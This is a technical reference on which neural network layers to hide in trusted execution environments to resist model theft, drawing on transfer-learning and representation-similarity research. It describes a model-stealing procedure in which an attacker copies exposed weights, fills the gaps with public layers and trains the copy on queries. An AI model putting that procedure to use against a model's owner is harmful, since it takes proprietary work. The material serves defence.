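# Which neural network layers hold model-specific value: evidence from transfer learning for choosing layers to shield

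## What layer shielding protects and what makes a layer model-specific

Layer shielding protects a neural network that runs on hardware its owner does not control, such as a customer's phone, a car or a server in another company's building. The owner places some of the network's layers inside a protected region of the processor and leaves the others in ordinary memory, where whoever holds the device can copy them. Protected regions are usually small or slow, so the owner has to choose which layers to shield. This is hard because some layers do much the same job in many models, and a thief can get those elsewhere for free.

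*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists companies' reasons for putting models on such hardware: privacy, response time, network bandwidth, and rules in healthcare and finance that restrict sending data to outside servers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) adds that cars and robots cannot depend on a remote server at all. But running a model this way puts its weights, which may have cost millions of dollars to train, on somebody else's machine. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected. The rest encrypted the model file, which gives limited protection because the weights have to be unencrypted in memory while the model runs.

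### Layers, pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes the result on. Early layers (also called shallow or bottom layers) are near the input, and late layers (also called deep or top layers) are near the output.

In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, a layer consists of small filters, often three weights high and three wide. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, so later filters can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. The last layer, called the classifier or head, turns the final maps into one score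 per class.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer has two parts. The attention part multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For each token, it then mixes the tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match that token's query. A fourth matrix converts the mixture back into the original format. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately through further matrices.

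Both parts have a residual connection, which means that the layer adds the part's output to its input instead of passing on the output alone. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer that receives x computes

h = x + Attention(x)

y = h + FeedForward(h)

and passes on y. If somebody deletes the layer, x still reaches the next one. In a plain chain of layers the same deletion would cut the only path. Many convolutional networks have residual connections too, including the ResNet family, a common test subject in shielding research.

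Few companies pretrain a large network themselves, which means training it from random weights on a large, general collection of images or text. Companies often take a public base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as a hospital's scans. The attacker wants to copy the resulting proprietary model, which the literature calls the victim model. During fine-tuning, the company may freeze some layers, leaving their weights unchanged while the others train. If the base model is public, a frozen layer in the victim is an exact copy of a public one, so putting it in secure hardware hides nothing from anyone who has identified the base model.

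### What a trusted execution environment does, and what it costs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory and computation the device's owner cannot read. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server version in which the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys the operating system never holds, and detects tampering. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software inside (attestation), so a company can ship an encrypted model and release the key only to a genuine TEE. The common form on phones, Arm TrustZone, splits the processor into a normal world, for the ordinary operating system and apps, and a secure world whose memory the normal world cannot access. TrustZone does not encrypt that memory, so Wang and colleagues leave physical attacks on it out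 of their threat model.

Running a whole language model in TrustZone's secure world is slow. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, on a development board comparable to a modern phone. Processing a 128-token prompt took 30.06 seconds of computation in the secure world, about 15 times the 1.94 seconds it took unprotected. Memory was also a problem, because the weights fill 7.5 GB even at eight bits each and TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous stretches of physical memory. Clearing an 8 GB stretch took 6.44 seconds on a board whose memory was already half full, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

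Most of the slowdown comes from losing the accelerator. The unprotected run used the board's neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for this kind of arithmetic, while the secure run had only the CPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports figures that separate this loss from the effect of isolation. On a desktop machine, a small four-layer language model produced 17.40 tokens per second on the GPU, 2.23 on the CPU without protection and 1.81 on the CPU inside a TEE, so isolation reduced the CPU's speed by about a fifth. On microcontrollers, the main constraint is memory. They have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), and even a compact network does not fit.

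Partial shielding runs some layers inside the TEE and the rest outside it on the fast processor, where an attacker can read their weights. In *SoK*, a survey of mobile AI security, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) class this as partitioned execution and distinguish it from obfuscated offloading, in which the TEE scrambles the weights, sends them to the GPU and unscrambles the results. Whether a given scrambling method is secure is a separate question from which layers to protect.

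Layers differ in what they cost to hide. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, count the operations in a convolutional layer as

2 × c_in × k² × h × w × c_out

where c_in and c_out are the numbers of maps entering and leaving, k is the filter's width, and h and w are the height and width of each output map. Take ResNet-18 on standard 224-pixel images. A typical early layer has 64 maps in and out at 56 by 56, and a typical late one has 512 maps at 7 by 7. Both come to about 231 million operations. But the early layer has 36,864 weights and the late one has 2,359,296, so a TEE that is short of memory may have room only for the early one. Every crossing between the TEE and the outside also takes time, which makes scattered layers dearer to hide than adjacent ones.

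There is now much less reason to hide only part of a model on cloud servers, because NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that extends the TEE to the GPU, so the whole model runs both protected and accelerated. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference on B200 GPUs, and 30–40% with software as shipped. For the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4–8%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger difference on the H100, with their two test models producing 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens per second when confidential mode was off. All of these slowdowns are much smaller than a factor of 15.

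Most of the newer large-memory TEEs support only cloud hardware, not phones or laptops, as Mao, Zhao and colleagues note in *Amulet* (2025). Researchers have begun to close this gap by letting the secure world use the phone's NPU. Wu and colleagues generated text this way only 0.57–6.29% slower than an unprotected system. The earlier TZ-LLM system of Wang and colleagues was 1.3–4.9% slower at the same job and took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce its first token. Both are prototypes on development boards, and Wu's team had to drive the NPU through a community reverse-engineering project because the vendor's software was closed. Phones on sale keep the NPU in the normal world. An owner who can fit the whole model in an accelerated TEE is better off doing that than choosing which layers to hide, but most phones, laptops and embedded devices don't offer that option yet.

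### The attacker

The attacker is the device's owner, or malicious software with equivalent access, who knows which layers the TEE holds and controls everything outside it. Zhang and colleagues set out the following procedure, which works against any choice of shielded layers.

1. Read the weights of the exposed layers from memory, and infer the architecture of the whole network from those layers and from the model's outputs.
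2. Assemble a surrogate model, with the exposed layers copied into their places. Fill the gaps with the matching layers of a public base model, or with random weights if no suitable public model exists.
3. Query the victim with a limited number of inputs and record its answers.
4. Train the surrogate on those inputs and answers until it imitates the victim.

Stealing accuracy is the surrogate's accuracy on the victim's task, and a lower value means better protection. An owner can measure it before shipping the model by simulating the attack. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) remove the labels from a small sample of data, relabel it with the victim model and train the surrogate on the result, typically for 100 passes. They then test the surrogate on validation data.

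Two assumptions in this procedure favour the defender. First, Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples, which means fewer than 500 for the image dataset CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images. But an attacker who owns the device is limited only by time unless the TEE counts queries, and Mao and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited queries. Second, the procedure assumes that the TEE returns only the predicted label and keeps the confidence scores inside. This assumption has some support, since all 24 popular Android apps that Zhang's team checked returned only labels. It fits image classifiers better than language models, which answer with passages of text.

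Stealing accuracy, the accuracy of the attacker's copy, is judged against two baselines. If every layer is exposed, the attacker copies the victim and matches its accuracy. If every layer is shielded and the model returns only labels, the attacker can still use queries and a public base model to train a surrogate with some accuracy. Partial shielding aims to get close to this label-only baseline with much less overhead. Protecting users' inputs and hiding which records were in the training set are separate goals from preventing model theft, and can favour different layers.

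### Measuring what a hidden layer buys

The following working definition is this reference's own. Let S be a set of layers, and let A(S) be the stealing accuracy when the TEE hides exactly those layers. The protection that S buys is

P(S) = A(nothing shielded) − A(S)

in percentage points. Take an invented image classifier with ten layers that is right 90% of the time, so that A(nothing shielded) is 90%. The owner hides layer 2. The attacker fills the gap from the public base model, trains the surrogate and reaches 89%, so hiding layer 2 has bought 1 point. Now the owner hides layer 9 instead, and the same attacker reaches only 80%. That buys 10 points. If hiding all ten layers would bring the attacker down to 40%, full shielding is worth 50 points, of which layer 9 alone delivers a fifth and layer 2 a fiftieth.

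These points are not additive across layers. Hiding layers 2 and 9 together might yield 11 points, 25, or barely more than 10, because the replacement layers have to work with each other and with the copied layers around them (co-adaptation). Ranking layers by hiding one at a time can therefore lead to choosing the wrong pair.

P(S) also depends on the attack used to measure it. The victim's accuracy is fixed, but a thief with more queries, a better public model or a better training method can raise A(S), which lowers P(S). A measured value is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the protection against a determined attacker. Small values need extra care because training involves random choices, and a one-point difference may disappear when someone repeats the attack with a different random seed.

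### Important, specific and costly to relearn

Three properties of a layer are easy to confuse. A layer is important if removing it or resetting its weights damages the model. It is specific if a layer taken from a model for another task or dataset does not work in its place, and general if one does. It is hard to relearn if an attacker needs many queries to train a working replacement.

Layer 2 of the invented classifier could be so important that deleting it might leave the model doing no better than guessing. But the attacker can replace it with layer 2 of the public base model, which works almost as well. Importance measures the effect of removing a layer, whereas in this kind of theft the attacker substitutes another layer for it.

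A layer can be specific to one model and still be easy to replace. Suppose a network built on ResNet-18 sorts scans into ten categories that only one hospital uses. No public model has a head for those categories, but the head has just 5,130 weights, and an attacker who already holds every layer beneath it may be able to train a decent substitute from a few hundred of the network's answers. A layer has model-specific value if it provides something that public models and a limited number of queries don't. Such a layer is hard to replace with a public one, hard to relearn from queries, and important enough to the output that a poor replacement would be noticeable.

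Sun and colleagues ran into this when they considered an existing importance score as a guide to shielding. The score rates each tensor (a block of weights, here smaller than a layer) by how much its updates reduce the training error. It gave too much weight to tensors that an attacker could easily retrain, often ones that merely had a lot of parameters, and to tensors that an attacker could take from the public model. Their replacement multiplies two terms:

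criticality = average importance per weight × (1 − cosine similarity of the victim's and the public model's attention)

"Attention" here means a map of the image regions that drive the network's decision, computed with Grad-CAM, and is unrelated to attention in transformers. Where the victim's map matches the public model's, the cosine similarity is 1, the second term is zero, and the tensor scores zero however important it is. Averaging over the weights keeps large tensors from scoring higher just because of their size. Neither term directly measures how many queries it would take to replace a tensor, and a tensor could differ a good deal from its public counterpart and still be quick to retrain. Sun's team uses the score to rank the tensors, then runs a simulated attack to decide how many to hide, with a target such as coming within one point of the label-only baseline.

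Whether a layer is general also depends on what the attacker can obtain. Suppose the company had fine-tuned its classifier from a base model that it trained in-house and never released. Nobody could download a matching layer 2, so hiding that layer might add more than one point of protection. If the company later published the base model, the extra protection would shrink, even on devices already sold. Keeping the base model private would also help less if layers from an unrelated public network served the attacker nearly as well.

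## The 2014 layer-transfer experiment on ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested whether layers from one network would work in another by transferring them, one depth at a time, and measuring how much performance dropped. Later studies of general and specific layers still use this method. Their paper, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, was about how general features are, not about model theft. They had noticed that image networks trained on different data, and even for different purposes, kept learning the same first-layer filters, which detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. The last layer is specific to its dataset because each output stands for one of that dataset's classes. The layers must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between, and nobody had measured where.

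### The design and the same-task control

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The team split the classes at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. For every n from 1 to 7, they then built a new network for task B:

1. Copy the first n layers from the network trained on A, and freeze them.
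2. Give the remaining 8 − n layers random weights.
3. Train those remaining layers on B's images.
4. Compare the result with the network that learned B from the start.

The paper calls the new network AnB, where n is the number of layers taken from A, so A3B has three. If A3B performs as well as the original B network, A's first three layers are general, at least for B. A layer that is general for one target task can be specific for another.

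A poor score has two possible causes. A's layers may detect things that B's classes don't need. Or the cut itself may have done the damage, because neighbouring layers that train together can come to depend on each other (co-adaptation) in ways that the new upper layers can't relearn while the lower ones are frozen. To separate the two, the team repeated the procedure with layers copied from the B network back into a network for B, which the paper calls BnB. These layers come from the right task, so specificity can't hurt them and any loss must come from the cut. The total loss then splits into two parts:

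acc(B) − acc(AnB) = [acc(B) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)]

The first bracket measures lost co-adaptation and the second measures specificity. In a made-up example, the original network scores 62%, B4B scores 57% and A4B scores 55%. The cut then accounts for 5 of the 7 lost points and the change of task for the other 2. The subtraction is valid only if cutting A's network does as much harm as cutting B's, which is a reasonable assumption for random halves of one dataset.

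### What the transfers cost

The original networks classified 62.5% of validation images correctly. Against that base, the frozen transfers came out as follows.

| Layers copied and frozen | Same-task control | Layers from the other half | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | None to explain |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Lost co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Larger loss | Lost co-adaptation |
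| 6 or 7 | Nearly back to base | Larger loss | Specificity |

According to the paper, the control's performance recovers at layers 6 and 7 because only one or two layers remain to relearn, which training does easily. Retraining is hardest when the network is split in the middle.

Even the specific layers were useful for new classes. With seven of its eight layers taken from A, the network lost only about 8 points of accuracy on classes those layers had not been trained on. The random split helps explain this. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for instance, and on average six or seven of them land in each half, so A's cat detectors also help with B.

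The team therefore split the classes again to make the two sets as different as possible, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other. The accuracy loss at layer 7 rose to 25 percentage points. That figure includes any damage from cutting the network, but there was little such damage in the control at that depth, so most of the loss is probably due to the layers being specific to their original task. Layers transferred from even this distant task did better than frozen random filters, whose accuracy fell to near chance when they filled three or more layers.

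When the copied layers could train too, the loss from cutting disappeared in the same-task control. Networks that started from A's layers outperformed networks trained only on B by 1.6 points on average over all seven depths, and by 2.1 points with five or more layers copied. They also beat the fine-tuned same-task control by 1.4 points, even though it had trained just as long, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

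Each network took nine and a half days to train on a GPU, so the team did few runs at each depth and averaged the gains over several depths to compensate. The change in the cause of the performance loss, from co-adaptation to specificity, is a more reliable finding than any small difference at a single layer.

### What the results imply for shielding

The paper did not study model theft, so applying its results to theft is an inference. If layers 1 and 2 transfer almost perfectly between tasks, an attacker who cannot see those layers in an ordinary photo classifier can replace them with layers from a public network.

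Most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from freezing the copied layers. An attacker can fine-tune those layers and avoid most of that loss, so the frozen results are a weaker reason to hide the middle layers than they first appear.

The BnB control is closer to real theft than the main experiment. If a company hides a model's last layers and exposes the rest, an attacker has the early layers and must relearn the late ones from the model's answers, which is nearly what happened in BnB. With 645,000 labelled images, relearning the last one or two layers recovered almost all of the network's performance. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe has fewer than 500 queries against a CIFAR-10 model. Hiding the last layers of such a network would therefore protect it mainly because the attacker would lack the data to relearn them.

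Fine-tuning can help even with little data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a course text, gives an example with just 30 target images and results averaged over eight random seeds. A network trained from scratch reached 63.6%, one with frozen pretrained layers 69.5%, and one that fine-tuned those layers 76.7%. Fine-tuning changed the pretrained layers about 30 times more slowly than the new classifier, to avoid damaging them. This is a toy network on an easy task, but it shows that fine-tuning can still beat freezing with an amount of data an attacker could obtain.

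If a company hides its model's first layers, an attacker could put public early layers beneath the company's late ones, a combination Yosinski's team did not test. Two separately trained networks may learn the same filters in a different order, in which case the late layers would receive feature maps in the wrong order and the attacker would have to retrain. If the company fine-tuned its model from the public one, the order is probably still the same, and the attacker can use the public layers without retraining.

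### How close a fine-tuned model stays to its public base

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured this closeness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays, and trained others on the same data from random weights. They measured distance from the pretrained weights as the square root of the summed squared differences. For photographs, the fine-tuned network ended at a distance of about 165 and the network trained from scratch at about 797. For chest X-rays, the distances were 237 and 598. Averaging the weights of two networks fine-tuned separately from the same start did not reduce accuracy, but averaging those of two networks trained from scratch reduced it severely.

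The change was also uneven, with distances between networks growing towards the output. On the X-rays, the team compared the fine-tuned network with its pretrained start using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. A thief with the right public base model therefore has better substitutes for early layers than the 2014 transfers between separately trained networks would suggest.

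Neyshabur's team also found that pretrained weights provide more than features. They cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. Smaller blocks reduced the accuracy advantage of pretraining on photographs and clip art, as expected if the network had been reusing its shape detectors, but not on line drawings. At every block size, the pretrained networks kept learning quickly, while the randomly initialised ones slowed drastically. A public model can therefore save an attacker time even if it was trained on quite different images.

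Some of this benefit may come only from the size of the weights. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) reports that pretraining had enlarged the last layer's weights, and that the benefit of transferring that layer vanished after rescaling. The benefit of the convolutional layers depended on how their weights varied together, which scale alone can't reproduce. A transfer experiment can therefore overstate a layer's value, because the layer may help the next network only through the size of its weights, which an attacker can set without copying anything.

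### Repetitions with other data and other networks

Radar images test the first layers more severely than another set of photographs would. Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, trained a network with five convolutional layers to distinguish three types of ship in satellite radar images. They copied and froze layers from networks trained on ImageNet photographs, radar images of land cover, or radar images of military vehicles. The network reached 84.4% when trained from scratch.

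| Source of the frozen layers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0% | 85.8% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 77.7% |
| Radar, land cover | 89.7% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| Radar, vehicles | 90.2% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 85.1% |

A first layer trained on photographs works nearly as well on radar images as one trained on radar. From the second layer on, layers trained on photographs do worse than those trained on radar, and by the fifth they do worse than no transfer at all. With only 346 test images, one percentage point is three or four ships, so the small ups and downs in the ImageNet row mean nothing. Training from scratch is also an easy baseline to beat here, because there were only 300 training images.

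An intermediate round of fine-tuning can improve public layers. Fine-tuning the ImageNet network first on land cover and then on vehicles raised the accuracy with four frozen layers from 85.8% to 90.2%. An attacker who can't find a public model for the victim's kind of image might make a better substitute in the same way, by first fine-tuning a less closely related model on related public data.

A similar ordering appeared in a task that didn't involve images. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) used networks with four hidden layers to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box, and moved the charge to make a new task. They divided the error after a frozen transfer by the error of the same-task control, so a perfectly general layer would score 1. The first two layers scored about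 5, which was general within the margin of error, and the fourth scored about 100,000. The third scored about 64 in networks with 8 units per layer and 18 in networks with 16.

Co-adaptation is the part of the 2014 result that has replicated least well. Huang and colleagues found so little in their radar network that they ignored it. Magill and colleagues saw a possible trace only in their narrowest network, and they found no benefit from fine-tuning transferred layers. In language models, the layers most sensitive to disruption may be elsewhere. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that swapping blocks of layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version reduced performance near the input or output, but did little harm or even helped slightly in the middle. One explanation in the paper is tighter coupling between neighbouring late layers, but this is a guess,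 because a swap alone can't distinguish coupling from specificity as Yosinski's control did. Even so, the middle of a network may not always be the hardest part to replace.

Later evidence gives more support to the effect of distance between tasks. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) replaced the split between man-made and natural classes with a correlation they could adjust. They joined two pictures of digits side by side, trained a network to name the left digit, and reused its layers to name the right one, varying how strongly the two digits were correlated. A new output layer on top of the old network was nearly enough when the correlation was high, but retraining more of the late layers improved accuracy a good deal when it was low.

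The same paper shows that class names can be a poor guide to the distance between tasks. A network trained to tell cats from dogs sorted camels from beds with high accuracy and no retraining, but did slightly worse than chance on coffee and coins. Mohamud and Brink suggest that this is because cats and beds tend to appear indoors, and dogs and camels outdoors. A company could therefore be wrong to think its late layers are unique because no public model has its labels, since a model trained on other labels may have learned incidental cues that also separate the company's classes.

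The depth at which general layers end also depends on the network. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) provides a small example, using networks that store images by mapping each pixel's position to a colour. The best point to freeze was the second layer in one architecture and the first in another, regardless of which images were used to train the transferred layers or to test them.

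For vision transformers, how the public model was pretrained matters more. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns to several of these models and measured how faithfully each layer kept the angle of the stripes, a typical general feature. In the DINO family, which is trained without labels, this information stayed strong to about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input, it collapsed after about 10%. The team then fine-tuned six models on nine visual tasks, varying the layer where fine-tuning began and freezing all earlier layers. Fine-tuning worked best when it began a quarter of the way through DINOv3 and about a tenth of the way through the AIMv2 model. Two companies that fine-tune transformers of the same size may therefore differ greatly in how many early layers a public copy can replace.

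Object detectors depart from the depth rule more clearly, though the evidence comes from a test of damage, not transfer. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measures how much of a detector's earlier ability is lost when it is fine-tuned for a narrow task with more or fewer layers frozen. In two of the four architectures, training more layers always did more damage. In a third, RF-DETR, the damage peaked at a middle setting, where the loss on one dataset was 43.60, compared with 12.00 at the deepest setting. In the fourth, training more layers did more damage on one dataset and less on the other.

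### When the first layers hold the value

In most of these experiments, the labels changed while the images stayed fairly ordinary. Lee, Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of change in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022). They trained a network on plenty of source data, then retrained one block of layers on a little target data and froze the rest.

The best block to retrain depended on what had changed. When the team corrupted CIFAR-10 images with effects such as blur and noise, retraining only the first block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for retraining the whole network and 52.6% for no retraining. When they left the images unchanged but permuted the labels, retraining only the last layer worked best, giving 93.8% compared with 85.9% for the whole network. For changes in between, such as new kinds of vegetable under the label "vegetable",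 retraining a middle block worked best.

In a vision transformer, the best layers to retrain also differed between two natural datasets. On tissue images from a new hospital, where lighting differs, retraining only the embedding layer (the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors) gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for the whole network and 87.5% for the last three layers. On satellite images from other regions and years, retraining the last three layers gave the best result, 44.9%, compared with 36.0% for the embedding layer.

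Lee's team explain this with a network of two layers:

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

Here B is the first layer's weights, v is the last layer's weights, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a new camera turns every input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the correct answers stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the network's original outputs exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx and the last layer receives the same input as before.

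Changing only v may not work when the inputs change. For example, the second of two input numbers might always have been zero in training, so that the first layer learned to read only the first. If the new camera swaps the two numbers, the first layer outputs zero for every input, and no choice of v can recover the missing information. If the correct outputs change instead, and each is multiplied by t, multiplying v by t is enough, whereas changing only the first layer may not be.

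A company that adapts a public photo classifier to an unusual sensor, such as a thermal camera, but keeps familiar categories could therefore end up with most of its model-specific value in the first layers. Its late layers might remain close to the public ones, in which case following the usual rule and hiding them would shield weights similar to those anyone can download. This too is an inference, and it is strongest if the company retrained only the early layers. Fine-tuning every layer may spread the change through the whole network.

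Lee's team also tested a way to find the layers that need to change that needs little compute. For each block of weights, they divided the size of the training gradient by the size of the weights, and let blocks with a higher ratio learn faster. After they added noise to one part of a network, the ratio was highest in the damaged layers. A company could compute this ratio on its public base model with its own data for a first hint of which layers will hold its value, though Lee's team did not test it for choosing layers to shield.

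First layers that are specific to a model may still be easy to relearn. In another test with deliberately added noise, the team damaged a network's first block. The network recovered to only 33.7% when they retrained the last layer, but to 92.5% when they retrained the first block itself. So a thief can't make up for a bad early layer by retraining the last one, but can retrain the early layer itself. On the corrupted images, retraining early layers helped even with one labelled image per class. An attacker who owns the thermal camera can collect images with it and have the victim label them.

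The first layer from ImageNet worked well on radar images, even though they are a very unusual kind of image. Huang and colleagues retrained every later layer to use the first layer's output, while Lee and colleagues kept the later layers fixed, which explains why their results seem to contradict each other. An attacker can either keep the victim's late layers and repair the early ones, or keep the public early layers and retrain everything above them. Hiding the first layers of a model for an unusual sensor therefore protects it only to the extent that both approaches are difficult with the queries available.

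## Whether separately trained networks learn the same layers

If a company trains its network from random weights or keeps its base model private, an attacker has only networks that other people trained separately. Hiding the company's early layers still conceals little if those networks have learned much the same ones.

To test whether two separately trained networks have learned the same layers, researchers feed both the same inputs and measure how similarly their layers respond, or join the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and check whether the combined network works. Comparing weights isn't enough, because two networks can learn the same features and store them in a different order.

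### Centred kernel alignment

The most common similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. To compute it, feed the same n inputs to both networks and record what the two layers output. The matrix X holds the first layer's outputs, with one row per input and one column per feature, and Y holds the second layer's. The layers can have different numbers of features. Subtract each column's average, so that every column is centred on zero. Linear CKA is then

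CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose two layers have one feature each, and their values on three inputs are x = (1, 0, −1) and y = (2, −1, −1). Both already average zero. YᵀX is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and its square is 9. XᵀX is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and YᵀY is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the denominator is 2 × 6 = 12 and the CKA is 9/12 = 0.75. With one feature per layer, CKA equals the squared correlation.

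XXᵀ is a table with a row and a column for every input, and each entry gives the similarity of two inputs in the first layer. Multiplying this table by the second layer's table, entry by entry, and adding up the products also gives 9. CKA therefore measures how similarly two layers group the inputs, so it works for layers of different widths.

Reordering a layer's features, rotating them, or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change the score. Older measures based on canonical correlation stay the same under any invertible linear mixing of the features. Kornblith's team proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many features as there are inputs, which is common in convolutional networks.

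### Convolutional networks

Kornblith's team tested similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer network, each trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, then checked whether it was in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the measures based on canonical correlation. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same layer-by-layer match across five ResNet-18 networks.

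This test checks only whether the right layer scores higher than the others. Its score could be 0.9 or 0.4, so a correct match doesn't mean the two layers are nearly the same.

The comparison closest to the shielding problem is between networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and 100 classes. The early layers were similar and the later ones were not, in line with the 2014 transfer results. Both sets of networks were much less similar to untrained ones, so the resemblance came from training. Wider networks were also more similar to each other, and their early layers needed fewer features than their late ones to reach a high similarity.

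Even matching layers in two networks trained from different random weights shared only part of what they represented, mainly the directions in which their activations varied most. In the 64-feature layer just before the classifier, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

Early layers also seem to depend more on the images than on the labels. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with real labels to networks trained on it with random labels. Early layers were as similar between the two groups as within them. But the paper's similarity measure identified the right layer only 11.1% of the time in Kornblith's test, so this is fairly weak evidence on its own.

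### Vision transformers and language models

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) computed CKA between every pair of layers within several ResNets and vision transformers. Early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers than in the ResNets, which had distinct early and late stages with little similarity between them.

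The team then compared the two kinds of network. The first half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the first quarter of the transformer's, and the second half resembled the next third. The last third of the transformer was less similar to anything in the ResNet. An attacker replacing early transformer layers with convolutional ones would therefore need more layers than they removed, and might find no good match for the last layers.

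Residual connections explain much of the similarity between layers. When Raghu's team trained transformers without these connections in one block, the layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Removing them from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%.

Hiding one transformer layer may still be worthwhile even though its exposed neighbours are so similar. With a residual connection, a layer's output resembles its input whenever the layer adds little, even if that addition is essential. Kornblith's team saw a related pattern in a ResNet, where the outputs after each addition resembled one another but the activations inside the blocks did not. To check whether two layers do the same job, an owner should compare what they add as well as their outputs.

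Early transformer layers are also less universal than early convolutional ones. Raghu's team found that the first layers of transformers trained on a very large image collection included attention heads that focused on nearby parts of the image. When trained on ImageNet alone, the biggest models didn't learn this local attention and performed much worse. The training objective also affects early layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* that switching a text model's objective for part of its training changed its first eight layers over nine times as much as changing the random seed did.

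For large language models, the broadest comparison is by Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, who studied 24 open-weight models from five developers, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used a different score from CKA:

1. Feed 2,048 web texts to both models and record each layer's activations at the last token.
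2. For each text, find the ten other texts whose activations are most similar according to a layer of the first model.
3. Do the same for a layer of the second model.
4. Count how many of the ten the two layers have in common, and average over all the texts.

Two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of these neighbours by chance. For one sample text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, although different companies trained the models. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more alike on average than other pairs of layers.

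Layers usually match by relative depth, so a layer 30% of the way through one model matches a layer about 30% of the way through another. The match is looser between models of very different sizes. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B corresponded almost one to one with those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B, but Llama's middle layers corresponded to a much smaller number of Mistral's layers.

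Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones. They cite an earlier study of older language models that found early layers more alike. An owner can't use the newer result, which covers more models, to identify a depth at which separately trained language models become clearly different.

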